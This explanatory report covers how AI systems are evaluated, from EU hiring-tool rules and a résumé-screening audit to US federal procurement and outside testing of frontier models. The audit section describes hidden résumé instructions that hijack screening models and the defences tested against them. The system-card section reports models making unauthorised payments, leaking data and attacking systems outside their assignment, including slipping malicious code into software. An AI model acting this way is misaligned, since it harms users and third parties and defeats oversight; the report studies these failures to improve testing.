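Suppose a company sells French hospitals a tool that ranks applications from nurses. A test on American software engineers would not be representative. Before testing, the company might write down that the tool must rank the better-qualified nurse higher in at least 95% of test pairs, and that changing an applicant's name may alter no more than 1% of decisions. Setting these thresholds in advance prevents the company from relaxing them after seeing the results.

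But the Act doesn't set the figures. A company that wrote down 80% instead of 95% could also comply if it could defend 80% as appropriate. The Act's definition of testing data mentions "an independent evaluation of the AI system", according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's annotated copy of the text. The developer can run this evaluation itself, without an independent evaluator.

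Testing for racial bias may require data on applicants' ethnicity, which European privacy law normally stops companies from processing. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, lets developers and employers use such data to find and correct bias. They may use it only if synthetic or anonymised data won't work, and they must delete the ethnicity data afterwards.

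Developers may also test a system on real applicants before launch, though the Act doesn't require it. They need a written plan and approval from the national authority. In many cases, they can assume approval if the authority doesn't respond within 30 days. A trial can last up to six months and be extended once for another six. Applicants must give informed consent and can withdraw, and the employer must be able to disregard or reverse the system's decisions. A silent trial, like those that hospitals run on sepsis alerts, would easily meet that last condition. The consent rule could bias the results, because applicants who agree to let a machine assess them may differ from those who refuse.

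### Who checks the developer

A conformity assessment is the process of showing that a high-risk system meets these requirements. For recruitment software, the developer does it alone. It checks that its quality management system complies with the Act, examines its own technical documentation, and confirms that its design process and its plans for monitoring the product after sale match that documentation. The first step resembles the organisational appraisals the FDA tried out, except that the company appraises itself. The developer then signs a declaration of conformity, keeps it for ten years, puts the CE mark on the product and enters the system in an EU database.

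Education, credit scoring and most other uses on the Act's list follow the same procedure as hiring software. Among the listed uses, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, can require an outside assessor, and their developers can often avoid one by following official technical standards in full. AI inside a regulated product, such as a medical device, goes through that product's approval procedure. This often involves a notified body, which is an outside organisation that a government has authorised to inspect and certify products.

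If the developer later makes a substantial modification, it has to repeat the assessment. Substantial modifications cover unplanned changes that affect compliance and any change to the system's intended purpose. The developer is normally the first to judge whether a change is substantial.

### Arguments for and against self-assessment

The Act's preamble justifies self-assessment on practical grounds. Professional certifiers have experience with the safety of machines and toys but little with discrimination by software, so the law limits their role "at least in an initial phase". If every hiring tool needed one of the few competent assessors, small companies might wait longest. Developers also know their systems best and can retest them after each update, and signing a declaration makes them responsible for its claims.

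These are good reasons not to require outside certification immediately, but weaker reasons to trust the result. The developer designs the test and loses sales if the product fails. It can get a favourable result without lying by choosing an easy test and reporting the score honestly. Honest figures can therefore be of little use to a buyer, as may have happened with Epic's first sepsis model.

Many developers also lack information they need. A company that builds a recruitment tool on another firm's language model is responsible for the finished product, but it may know little about how that firm trained the model. Punzi and colleagues argue that such gaps can prevent a developer from gathering the evidence the Act demands, and then make it harder for employers to oversee the tool. The Act has separate rules for makers of general-purpose models, and it requires the model's supplier and the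 tool's developer to agree in writing on the information and technical access the developer needs. The 2026 amendments added fines for breaking this duty. A small recruitment company may still have little power to negotiate with a large AI laboratory.

An outside assessor would help most in choosing the test, but it wouldn't solve the information problem unless it could inspect the model's internals. A certifier that developers choose and pay also has its own reason to be lenient. A regulator could do much of the useful checking without certifying anything, by buying access to a few tools each year and testing them with its own CVs.

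### Fines and the timetable

The Act relies on fines to keep developers honest. A company that breaks the rules for high-risk systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For misleading the authorities, the maximum is €7.5 million or 1% of turnover. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two figures, and the 2026 amendments extended this to somewhat larger firms.

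Suppose proper testing would cost a company €1 million. With a fine of €15 million, skipping the tests costs more on average than doing them only if the chance of being caught and fined is above about 7%. For a company with a turnover of €20 million, the highest possible fine is €600,000, which is less than the cost of the tests even if the authorities are certain to catch it. Authorities can also order a product off the market, which is probably the greater threat to a small company with one product.

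None of these duties applies to hiring software yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the amendments, which came into force on 27 July according to COBALT's *Digital omnibus on AI*, postponed them to 2 December 2027. The date for AI in regulated products is 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council said the delay was needed because technical standards were late and countries had been slow to set up enforcement authorities.

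A developer that lawfully sells one copy of a tool before the deadline can keep selling that tool without a conformity assessment until it significantly changes the design, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. This gives developers a reason to launch in November 2027 instead of January 2028. The advantage may not last for tools built on language models, because developers often replace the underlying model, but that depends on whether authorities treat a new model as a significant design change.

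### How a paired-résumé test works

A paired-input test gives a system two inputs that differ in one respect. The output should change if that difference matters for the job and stay the same if it doesn't. The method suits recruitment well because the tester doesn't need to know who would have been the best hire.

*Can AI Judge You?*, a November 2026 audit by Roy, Majumdar and Deb, compares two résumés for a software engineering job. The advertisement asks for experience with back-end systems and three skills: building interfaces between programs, automated testing and SQL, a language for querying databases. The first résumé shows all of them, and the second is identical except that the evidence for the three skills has been removed. MiniMax-M3, a Chinese language model, correctly scored the second résumé lower, giving the first an average of 72.0 out of 100 over 20 attempts and the second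 59.5. But when the researchers asked for a simple decision, it shortlisted both résumés every time, so an employer who used only its decisions would not have seen the difference.

A test for bias works the same way, except that the tool's decision should not change. Say a tester submits 500 résumés twice, once under a man's name and once under a woman's, and the tool makes the same decision for 460 of them. In the other 40 pairs, it shortlists only the man 28 times and only the woman 12 times. If the names made no difference, those 40 should split roughly evenly, and chance would produce a split at least this uneven in only about one test in 60. That is fairly strong evidence of bias, even though the tool treated 92% of the pairs identically.

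### What the hiring audit found

Roy and colleagues tested four models whose weights anyone can download: MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Nemotron-3-Ultra and GPT-OSS-120B. They took 14 job descriptions from India, in fields from law to medicine, and had GPT-5.6 write a qualifying résumé for each. They then made 15 versions of each résumé by removing up to three required qualifications or adding up to three preferred ones, for a total of 210. Each model judged every version 20 times, for 16,800 evaluations in all.

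The table shows in how many of the 14 jobs the models' judgements fell when required qualifications disappeared.

| Model | Shortlisting, one removed | Shortlisting, three removed | Score, one removed | Score, three removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 1 | 5 | 12 | 13 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 7 | 12 | 11 | 14 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 0 | 2 | 11 | 14 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10 | 11 | 14 | 14 |

Scores look far better than yes-or-no decisions at picking up missing qualifications, but this is partly because any drop in the average score counted, however small. The same score can also mean different things from different models. The cut-off that best matched a model's own shortlisting decisions was 53 for MiniMax and 73 for DeepSeek, so an employer that switched models and kept its old cut-off could start rejecting people it would previously have interviewed. A developer that used MiniMax could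 honestly declare that its tool noticed missing qualifications in 13 of 14 jobs if it tested scores, or in 5 of 14 if it tested yes-or-no decisions.

The answer key isn't perfect either. When 15 experts compared pairs of résumés, about 80% of their judgements matched the intended order. In the rest, the experts saw no difference or preferred the version meant to be weaker.

All four models picked the stronger of two résumés much more often when it came second. DeepSeek and Nemotron picked it less than half the time when it came first. The models also favoured the last position when they ranked four candidates. An employer can correct for some of this bias by running each comparison in both orders and having a person review the pairs with conflicting results.

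The results on names were more reassuring. The researchers tested each résumé under 80 Indian names and found no statistically significant difference in scores between surnames associated with India's protected castes and tribes and other surnames. Individual scores could still differ sharply, as when GPT-OSS gave the same weakened résumé 55 under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy. But with so many names to compare, some wide gaps are likely to occur by chance, and others ran in the opposite direction.

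In a parallel test with 400 first names associated with five racial and ethnic groups, three models showed no significant differences and Nemotron showed 29. Nemotron gave one surgeon's résumé a median score of 78 with Hispanic men's names and 85 with South Asian women's names. These results are in the paper's appendix, while its introduction reports "little or no bias" in any of the models.

### Instructions from people with no right to give them

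Applicants have begun to hide messages to AI screeners in their résumés. The audit therefore tested whether the models followed instructions from people without the authority to give them. In one experiment with 56 résumés, an ordinary user told the model to drop a mandatory qualification and shortlist the candidate. With no rule about who could do this, the models complied 65% of the time. Spelling out users' permissions cut that to 6%, and also marking which words came from the user reduced it to about 1%. A model that refused every request would do well on this test, but a manager couldn't use it to make a legitimate exception. With both protections in place, three of the four models always followed authorised users' instructions.

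Instructions inside résumés were harder to stop. One claimed that a manager had already chosen the candidate, and it told the model to mark every requirement as met. Without protection, three of the four models often obeyed such instructions. For GPT-OSS, a warning that the résumé was evidence and not a source of instructions was enough. MiniMax and DeepSeek improved greatly when the researchers also put a symbol between all the words of the résumé to show the model where the text came from. Even with both protections, Nemotron still obeyed the instructions. According to the paper's summary, protection cut the rate from about 96% to below 6%, but a company using Nemotron shouldn't count on that reduction.

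In all 93 cases where an unauthorised request reversed a decision, the model's stated reasons also contained new faults, such as listing a missing qualification as present. A recruiter who relied on those reasons could easily miss the manipulation.

The audit used invented résumés, didn't test any commercial hiring product, and can't show whether the models pick people who do the job well. It also didn't test attackers who adapt to each defence. It is still a very useful template for the tests a developer should run before signing a declaration. An employer or a regulator could repeat most of it with only a set of résumés and access to the tool.

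### New York's independent audits

Under New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, an employer that uses an automated tool to screen people for a job in the city must get a bias audit from an independent auditor every year. This duty falls on the employer, whereas the European conformity assessment is the developer's job. The auditor can't have built, sold or used the tool, or have a financial interest in the company that did. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool at least 10 business days in advance (Langley, 2026, *NYC Local Law 144*).

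The audit is much narrower than the European requirements. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. If a tool selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the women's impact ratio is 24 ÷ 30 = 0.8. The auditor does this for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of them. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

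An impact ratio doesn't show whether the tool recognises good candidates. A program that picked people at random would have ratios close to 1 and would be worthless. The audit also leaves out age and disability, and has no tests for order or hidden instructions. A low ratio may reflect real differences in applicants' qualifications, and a ratio close to 1 can miss bias. In the example of the 500 paired résumés, if the tool shortlisted 250 of them under men's names, it shortlisted 234 under women's. The ratio is 0.94, though the paired test found fairly strong evidence of bias.

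Compliance seems to have been poor, though it is hard to measure. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers, where they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Many of the other employers may not have broken the law, because it covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An outsider can't tell an employer that has no such tool from one that is ignoring the law.

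In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective" and criticised how the responsible agency handled complaints and reviewed companies, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff looked at 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, where the agency had found one. The agency has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

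Fines in New York start at $500, so employers had little to fear even if the agency caught them. European fines are far larger, but offenders still pay them only if caught. If European authorities caught only one violation in 17, a €15 million fine would cost an offender about €0.9 million on average, slightly less than the €1 million that the company in the earlier example saved by skipping its tests.

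## How the US government tests AI before buying or using it

European law leaves most testing of hiring software to the company that sells it, but a large buyer can also test products itself. US federal agencies reported 1,700 uses of AI in 2024, more than twice as many as in 2023, according to Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) in *The Law of Evaluation*. In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued two memoranda telling agencies how to test AI. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) covers using AI, and *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) covers buying it.

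Neither memorandum applies to AI that is part of a national security system, and intelligence agencies are exempt from the main safeguards. Many military uses therefore fall under the defence department's own policies.

### Which uses count as high-impact

The strictest rules cover "high-impact" AI. A system is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights, their health and safety, their access to things like housing, credit, jobs and government services, or on critical infrastructure. This definition applies whether or not a person oversees the decision.

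OMB lists purposes for which it presumes AI is high-impact, including diagnosing patients, screening applicants for federal jobs, identifying criminal suspects and detecting benefit fraud. An official who thinks a listed use doesn't meet the definition of high-impact has to explain why in writing, and the agency has to publish a summary.

The interpretation of "principal basis" matters a great deal. Suppose software flags 500 of 10,000 benefit claims, and an investigator examines each one from scratch. The agency could argue that any penalty rests on the investigator's findings. But the software still determined which 500 families were investigated, and the investigation itself harms families that did nothing wrong.

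### What an agency has to do before launch

Before an agency starts using a high-impact system, it must run tests that reflect "expected real-world outcomes" and plan how to reduce the risks. The memorandum sets no pass mark, so each agency decides how many errors to accept.

Agencies often can't inspect a commercial model's code or training data, but they can send the system test cases and study its answers, or give the vendor the test data and get the results back. The second method is much weaker because a vendor could run the test several times and report only the best result, as developers could with their private variants on Chatbot Arena.

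The agency also has to write an impact assessment that compares the system's expected benefits with the agency's existing process, describes the data behind the system, and covers its costs and its effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone at the agency who didn't help develop the system reviews the assessment, and an official signs to accept the risk. The reviewer can point out gaps, but the memorandum doesn't give the reviewer a veto. Because the reviewer works for the agency that wants the system, the review is less independent than an outsider's would be.

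After launch, the agency has to monitor the system, train the staff who use it and, where appropriate, let people appeal its decisions. If a system doesn't comply, the agency has to stop using it.

An agency's chief AI officer can waive one of these requirements if meeting it would increase the overall risk or seriously impede critical operations. The officer must justify the waiver in writing, report it to the budget office within 30 days and recertify it every year. The National Archives allows waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review.

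Pilots of limited scale and duration are also exempt, though agencies should still apply the safeguards where practicable and let people opt out where possible. The exemption makes sense because agencies often get evidence about real use from pilots. But the memorandum doesn't say how small or short a pilot must be. A year-long pilot of a fraud detector on 2% of five million claims would still cover 100,000 claims.

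### Testing before signing a contract

Some contracts forbid testing. Ho and colleagues describe a leading law school that nearly agreed to licence terms that banned any "test or review" of a new AI product. The school, which had its own experts in AI governance, got the restriction removed in last-minute negotiations.

OMB's purchasing rules should prevent this in federal contracts. Since the end of September 2025, agencies inviting bids for AI have had to test the proposed products "to the greatest extent practicable" before choosing one. They should also seek demonstrations in realistic scenarios, on networks like their own. These demonstrations can reveal far more than a sales presentation, especially if the agency chooses the test cases.

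The contract must also let the agency keep testing the product after buying it, such as every quarter. The agency must use its own data for independent evaluations. The data should be as similar as possible to what the system will process in use, and the vendor shouldn't have access to them. This is hard to reconcile with the other memorandum, which lets agencies give test data to vendors. An agency that has to do so could withhold a second set of cases to check the vendor's results.

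The rules are weaker on updates. OMB encourages but doesn't require agencies to make vendors show that a new version meets performance standards before releasing it, or restore the old version if the new one falls short. Within a few months, an agency that leaves these terms out of its contract could be using a different model from the one it tested.

### What agencies had done by the deadline

Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to put the safeguards for high-impact AI in place or stop using it. For its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, the government technology news site FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done.

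The Department of Veterans Affairs reported the most, filling in all nine compliance fields in its public inventory for 90 high-impact uses, including software that helps review colonoscopies and breast exams. It retired another four uses or moved them back to the stage before deployment. The Department of Labor said it had paused or ended every use that didn't meet the standards.

Other agencies' records had gaps. NASA said its one high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that the independent review was unfinished. The State Department's inventory had no information about appeals for either of its two remaining high-impact uses.

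The departments of Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Transportation and Commerce did not answer FedScoop or post updated inventories. Homeland Security was using an app called Mobile Fortify, which lets agents photograph people and check their identity against a database. A false match could lead to a wrongful arrest like that of Robert Williams in Detroit. The department had been under a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days, but similar requirements had been in place since March 2024, so it had about two years to prepare.

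Two agencies complied partly by reclassifying systems. The Department of Energy decided that two Microsoft Copilot tools were not high-impact, and the Environmental Protection Agency decided the same about a records system. These decisions may well be right, since an assistant that drafts emails is rarely the main basis for a decision about anyone's rights. However, reclassifying a system in this way removes the duty to test it, and FedScoop had earlier reported that agencies differed in how thoroughly they made these judgements.

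A completed inventory field shows that an agency has addressed a requirement, but not how hard the test was or how well the system did. A veteran having a colonoscopy would also want to know how many growths the software misses and whether anyone tested it at hospitals like theirs.

### Whether the system works and whether the mission succeeds

The US Air Force has decades of experience testing equipment before lives depend on it. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) describes two kinds of test that the Air Force uses. Developmental testing checks whether a system meets its technical specification. Operational testing checks whether representative personnel can complete a mission with the system in realistic conditions.

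Suppose a contractor builds software that finds vehicles in aerial images. A developmental test might check that it finds 95% of the vehicles in a set of stored images and takes less than two seconds per image. In an operational test, ordinary analysts would use it on a night shift, with cloudy images and other work to do. Evaluators would check whether the commander got the right location in time. The software could pass the developmental test but fail the operational one because it raised so many false alarms that the analysts had learned to ignore its alerts.

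Most tests that AI developers publish are closer to developmental testing. They can miss gaps like the one the Oxford experiment found between medical chatbots working alone and people using them.

The Air Force has traditionally finished developmental testing of an aircraft before starting operational testing. A design that fails operational testing goes back to the engineers, and one that passes is cleared for use. The National Academies conclude that this sequence doesn't work for AI. A deployed model is certain to encounter conditions that were missing from its training data, so engineers have to keep retraining it, and each retrained model is partly a new product.

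Each new version needs testing under both the old conditions and the new ones. If engineers retrain the vehicle finder on snowy images, for example, it may get better in snow and worse in the desert. They also need the sensor data from when the model failed, so aircraft must be able to store it and send it back. Commercial tools for this are often designed for a fast, constant connection, which a unit close to the fighting may not have.

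In 2023 the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for testing AI or adding it to its major programmes. One speaker told a National Academies committee, "We are not classically trained to do this". Project Maven, a Pentagon project that uses AI to analyse surveillance images, had been added outside the usual acquisition process to a major intelligence system already in service. The Air Force may have made progress since then.

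### Comparing people, AI and the two together

In March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, which helps the US armed forces adopt commercial technology, invited proposals for a single system that could test any developer's AI. The defence journalist Peck reported that the unit wanted to compare people alone, AI alone, and people working with AI. The system would also measure users' workload, simulate failing networks, and attack the models to see whether an enemy could confuse or take control of them.

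Testing the AI alone leaves out how people use its answers, and testing only the team of people and AI can't show whether the AI helped, because the people might have done as well without it. An evaluator who tests the AI alone, the people alone, and the team can also see where a problem arises. For example, if the AI alone does better than the team, people may be overruling it when it's right.

The simulated network failures matter because people can come to depend on a tool. Suppose analysts find 70 of 100 vehicles without AI and 88 with it. When the connection fails, analysts used to the tool find only 60, because they are out of practice or waste time waiting for it. On average, the tool helps if the connection is down less than 64% of the time. But an enemy will try to cut the connection during an attack, when failing to spot vehicles does the most damage, so a commander might reasonably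 turn down a tool that improves the average. The commander could also have analysts practise without the tool and then test them again.

This is a better design than most evaluations that AI developers publish. But it was only a request for proposals, so it is not evidence that the models already in military use had passed such tests.

### Sharing tests between agencies

Civilian agencies often consider the same few commercial models, so they can save money by sharing some of the testing. In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, announced a partnership with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments*, NIST's AI centre will help GSA choose and interpret benchmarks and run hands-on tests "within real federal workflows".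 The work supports USAi, a GSA platform where agencies can try different models. The partners also plan to write checklists for other agencies.

Shared testing works best for faults that matter in almost any job, such as leaking private data or following instructions hidden in a document. It can't replace local tests, because an agency that wants to use a model for disability claims still has to find out how well the model works with the agency's own claims, forms and staff.

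The questions on any widely used test can end up in a model's training data. Suppose a model can answer 70% of questions of a certain kind, but has memorised the answers to 30 of the 100 on a test. It will get those 30 right and about 49 of the other 70, for a score of 79%. In July 2026 NIST announced the AI Technology Evaluation, a platform that will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Unpublished questions are much harder to memorise, but outsiders can't check them for mistakes. NIST would do well to let a few independent experts inspect them.

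NIST has also tried more realistic testing. In a pilot described by Ho and colleagues, 51 people tried to make seven AI applications misbehave, 19 others tried them out as users, and experts reviewed the results. The groups often disagreed. Users rated one application's risk at 5.0 out of 10, while the experts rated it 3.6. For another application, the experts saw more risk than the people attacking it did. An evaluation by only one group would have missed some of what the others noticed.

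Ho and colleagues found no public evidence that NIST was continuing this work after a 2025 reorganisation, which shifted its AI centre's focus to national security and foreign models. The partnership with GSA could revive some of it. GSA didn't answer FedScoop's questions about its current evaluation practices or whether it would publish its assessments, so it is unclear how much the public will learn from the results.

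### What a supplier's record adds

Federal buyers have long considered a supplier's past performance alongside its price and proposal. Officials rate contractors on criteria such as quality, punctuality and cost control, and other officials consult the ratings when they award later contracts. These ratings form a formal track record, which is better evidence than a well-known name.

How well a contractor's rating predicts the quality of its next AI system depends on what officials measured. Ho and colleagues looked at the Department of Homeland Security's report on its Automated Targeting System, which picks out travellers and cargo that may be a threat. The department said it was beating every target, including those for uptime, the number of shipments inspected and the value of drugs seized. None of its measures covered accuracy or false alarms. A contractor rated on measures like these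 could get top marks for software that wrongly stopped thousands of travellers.

Past-performance ratings are therefore probably more useful for predicting whether a supplier will deliver on time and fix faults than whether its next model will be accurate. They also favour established suppliers, although OMB wants agencies to look for newcomers as well. Agencies could check the ratings against later test results on their own data. The new purchasing rules should produce many such results, but agencies would need to keep and share them.

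A supplier can also lose the government's business for reasons unrelated to its test results. By March 2026, a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon had led to a government-wide ban on the company. FedScoop suggests that the dispute was about permitted uses and mentions no failed test. Meanwhile, GSA was proposing a contract clause that would require AI companies to let the government integrate their technology with its systems for "any lawful Government purpose".

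There are reasonable arguments for such a clause. Elected officials and courts are responsible for deciding what the government may do, and an agency can't stop to negotiate with a software company during an emergency. But a supplier may know that its system is unreliable for some lawful uses, or may object to them on moral grounds. A model that summarises documents well could be dangerous if used to choose military targets, even if the law allowed both uses.

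A contract could partly meet both concerns by allowing any lawful use that the agency has tested first. That would address a supplier's worries about reliability but not its moral objections.

Neither a ban of this kind nor a place on the government's list of approved suppliers is evidence of how well a company's models work. An agency that had tested an Anthropic model and found it the best for a job would still have had to replace it, and the test results for that model couldn't show whether the replacement was good enough.

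### Whether existing law already requires more

The budget office can withdraw its memoranda at any time, and the 2025 pair replaced two from the year before. Ho and colleagues argue that agencies already have a firmer basis for testing AI in older laws and regulations that were not written with AI in mind:

- The Government Performance and Results Act of 1993 requires agencies to set goals, measure their results and compare the two.
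- The Evidence Act of 2018 requires agencies to plan studies of their significant programmes. Official guidance on the act treats randomised trials as one of the best ways to measure a programme's effects.
- The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for government purchases, lets agencies demand a prototype for testing before they commit to buying a new product, and requires them to check that what they receive meets the contract.

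Ho and colleagues argue persuasively that agencies have the authority to test AI, but their own evidence shows that agencies have rarely used these laws to do so. In 2024 the Department of Homeland Security reported 26 uses of AI that could affect people's rights, but its evaluation plan for 2025 mentions none of them. Agencies have also learned to set goals they know they can meet. Ho and colleagues accept that testing under these laws could become an empty exercise, and say this depends on whether agencies measure the right outcomes, give independent evaluators access, and penalise vendors whose systems fall short.

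A randomised trial at Colorado's labour department shows what better testing can add. The department tried out a generative AI assistant that helps staff establish the facts of benefit claims. Staff liked it and got better results than in earlier years, but the trial found no time saving compared with staff who worked without it. Without that control group, the department could easily have credited the AI with an improvement that had other causes. The trial also suggested that the assistant made different reviewers' decisions more consistent, which a before-and-after comparison of speed would have missed.

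The main objection to such trials is that they cost money and delay useful tools. Ho and colleagues reply that testing can speed up innovation by helping good products stand out from well-marketed ones and showing developers what to improve. That is plausible, but they offer no figures for it, and the delay can harm people who are waiting months for a disability payment.

A trial doesn't have to cause much delay, however. Suppose a tool would save each of an agency's 40 offices 50 hours of work a month. Making 20 of them wait six months for the tool would lose 6,000 hours. But if the agency could install it in only 20 offices during those six months anyway, the trial would lose no hours. The agency would only have to choose the first 20 offices at random and keep records for all 40. Even that may be too much trouble for a low-stakes tool, and Ho and colleagues would reserve trials for high-stakes,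 high-priority projects.

The shortage of evaluators is harder to overcome. The Treasury has more than 100,000 employees but fewer than five full-time evaluation staff. GSA's Office of Evaluation Sciences, which had completed more than 120 studies for agencies since 2015, no longer exists under the second Trump administration. Ho and colleagues suggest that agencies borrow experts from universities and that charities pay for some of the trials. Both would help, but an agency also needs permanent staff who can retest a system whenever the vendor changes it.

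## Outside testing of the most capable models before release

The companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, which can write software, answer medical questions and carry out tasks on a computer, test each one before release and often let a few outsiders test it too. These tests are mostly for severe dangers, such as help with making a biological weapon. An agency with few evaluators of its own may hope to rely on them, but a benefits office, for example, needs to know whether the model can read its claims correctly.

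### What a system card contains

A developer publishes its test results in a system card, a report released with the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published on September 3, 2026, covers three main kinds of test.

Capability tests measure what a model can do, including things that could be dangerous. In one, Astra answered 322 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments and got 56% right, compared with an average of 22% for expert virologists. When a model scores high on a test of a dangerous ability, its developer is supposed to respond with stronger safeguards. OpenAI has a "Critical" warning level for hacking, which a model reaches if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Astra was the company's first model to reach it.

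These scores depend on how testers count refusals. On 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63%, below the experts' 80%. Counting refusals and deliberately incomplete answers as correct raises its score to 90%. OpenAI reports both figures and uses the higher one to judge danger. This is sensible because a model that refuses to answer may still have the knowledge, and someone may find a way to extract it.

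Behavioural tests measure what a model tends to do when it has a choice. OpenAI put Astra in simulated workplaces with email, messaging and sales software, and gave it ambiguous instructions. In 3.4% of runs it did something unintended, such as making an unauthorised payment or leaking data. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, did so in 18.8%.

Safeguard tests check whether people can get around a model's protections. Gray Swan, a security company, tried 1,810 attacks that hid instructions in material the model would read while working. It estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed at least once in 8.5% of scenarios with Astra and 27.0% with Sol. In OpenAI's own test of hidden instructions, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks, but that figure is an average for single attempts. If every attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, an attacker would have a 50% chance of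 getting through at least once in about 330 attempts. A company whose AI agent reads thousands of emails from strangers should therefore ask how well the model resists repeated attacks.

System cards can also change after release. On September 22, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, because it had misconfigured the test. OpenAI was right to publish the correction, but a hospital that had copied the scores on launch day would have had the wrong ones.

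### Why a pass says little about a particular job

A model can pass a test for dangerous capabilities because it lacks ability in the subject being tested. A model that couldn't answer any virology questions would be very safe in that respect, but it might be a poor clinical assistant for the same reason.

Even the medical scores in a system card leave out most of what a hospital needs to know. Astra's raw score on HealthBench Professional, the version for clinicians' questions, was 68.2 out of 100. OpenAI deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, because long answers have more chances to meet the marking criteria. Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, which reduced its score to 64.7. The adjustment is reasonable, but neither score shows whether Astra can summarise a patient's notes without dropping an allergy, or whether a tired doctor would notice the omission.

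Many of the tests also examine the model without the finished product's safeguards. The same model can end up in very different systems within weeks. By September 29, for example, OpenAI had added an appendix to Astra's card about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra.

In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) propose that every finding should apply only within a stated boundary. The boundary would specify the software version, its purpose, its users, the data and tools it works with, and anything the evaluator left out. A finding would not carry over automatically to another workplace or group of users, and would never apply to a developer or brand in general. A hospital that wants to rely on someone else's test can compare each of these items with conditions on its own wards. But Kalkar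 and colleagues point out that organisations adopting AI rarely have the information they need from the developer to test it properly in their own setting.

### What outsiders can find

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, says outside assessments can confirm a developer's claims, add independent methods and supply expertise the developer lacks. Government institutes and private evaluators both do this work, sometimes on versions of a model with some safeguards removed. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* says that one such version found a way past some systems that screen orders for synthetic DNA, though the method would be inconvenient for a criminal. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra found a previously unknown flaw in a widely used database system and wrote a working attack on it.

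Testers can prove that a model has a dangerous ability by finding one working attack. If they find none, that is only weak evidence that the model lacks the ability, because a different tester with more time or better instructions might have succeeded.

Two tests of Astra show how much the choice of tester can matter. Both measured whether it would attack systems outside its assignment when it got stuck on a difficult hacking exercise. OpenAI planted two tempting services near the real target. Astra never attacked them, while Sol did in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) instead simulated an exercise in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, for example by inventing identities to slip malicious code into other people's software.

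OpenAI included both results in its card and warned that its own result of zero was limited evidence. When AISI's instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, attacks fell to 2 in 500 runs. Anyone who gives an agent a task can apply this finding by writing down what is off limits. The test was designed to tempt the model, so the remaining 0.4% is not an estimate of how often attacks would happen in ordinary office work.

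### Short deadlines and close ties

SecureBio, a non-profit, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test Astra's biological capabilities but got four and cut back the scope of its work, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Under AEF-1, the voluntary standard SecureBio follows for the conditions of independent testing, such an evaluation is expected to often need at least 20 business days. Other tests also had short deadlines. SecureBio had access to the earlier GPT-5.5 from April 2 to April 9, and Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour, had three days with Astra. AISI ran out of time to finish its tests of how well people could monitor Astra during long tasks.

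Developers keep adjusting a model until shortly before launch, so an evaluator who starts early tests a slightly different model from the one customers get. One solution is to give evaluators a month with an early version and a few days to repeat the most important tests on the final one. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, gave NPR a less charitable explanation for the rushed testing, saying the companies "have all the bargaining power".

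Evaluators also depend on the companies in less obvious ways. METR, which ran the study of programmers' use of AI described earlier, has disclosed that it has a reason to stay on cordial terms with developers because it needs access to unreleased models and free computing. It shares a building with some of their staff, and people working on one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with AI company employees. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, is among those who have questioned its independence, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. METR replies that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. It also says in its report that it controls its own research methods, and it recently adopted a conflict-of-interest policy.

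METR's disclosures make its work easier to judge. A rule against all such ties might leave nobody to do that work. Only a few dozen organisations in the world evaluate AI in this way. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluation for the British government, told NPR that people with the right expertise have probably crossed paths during their careers.

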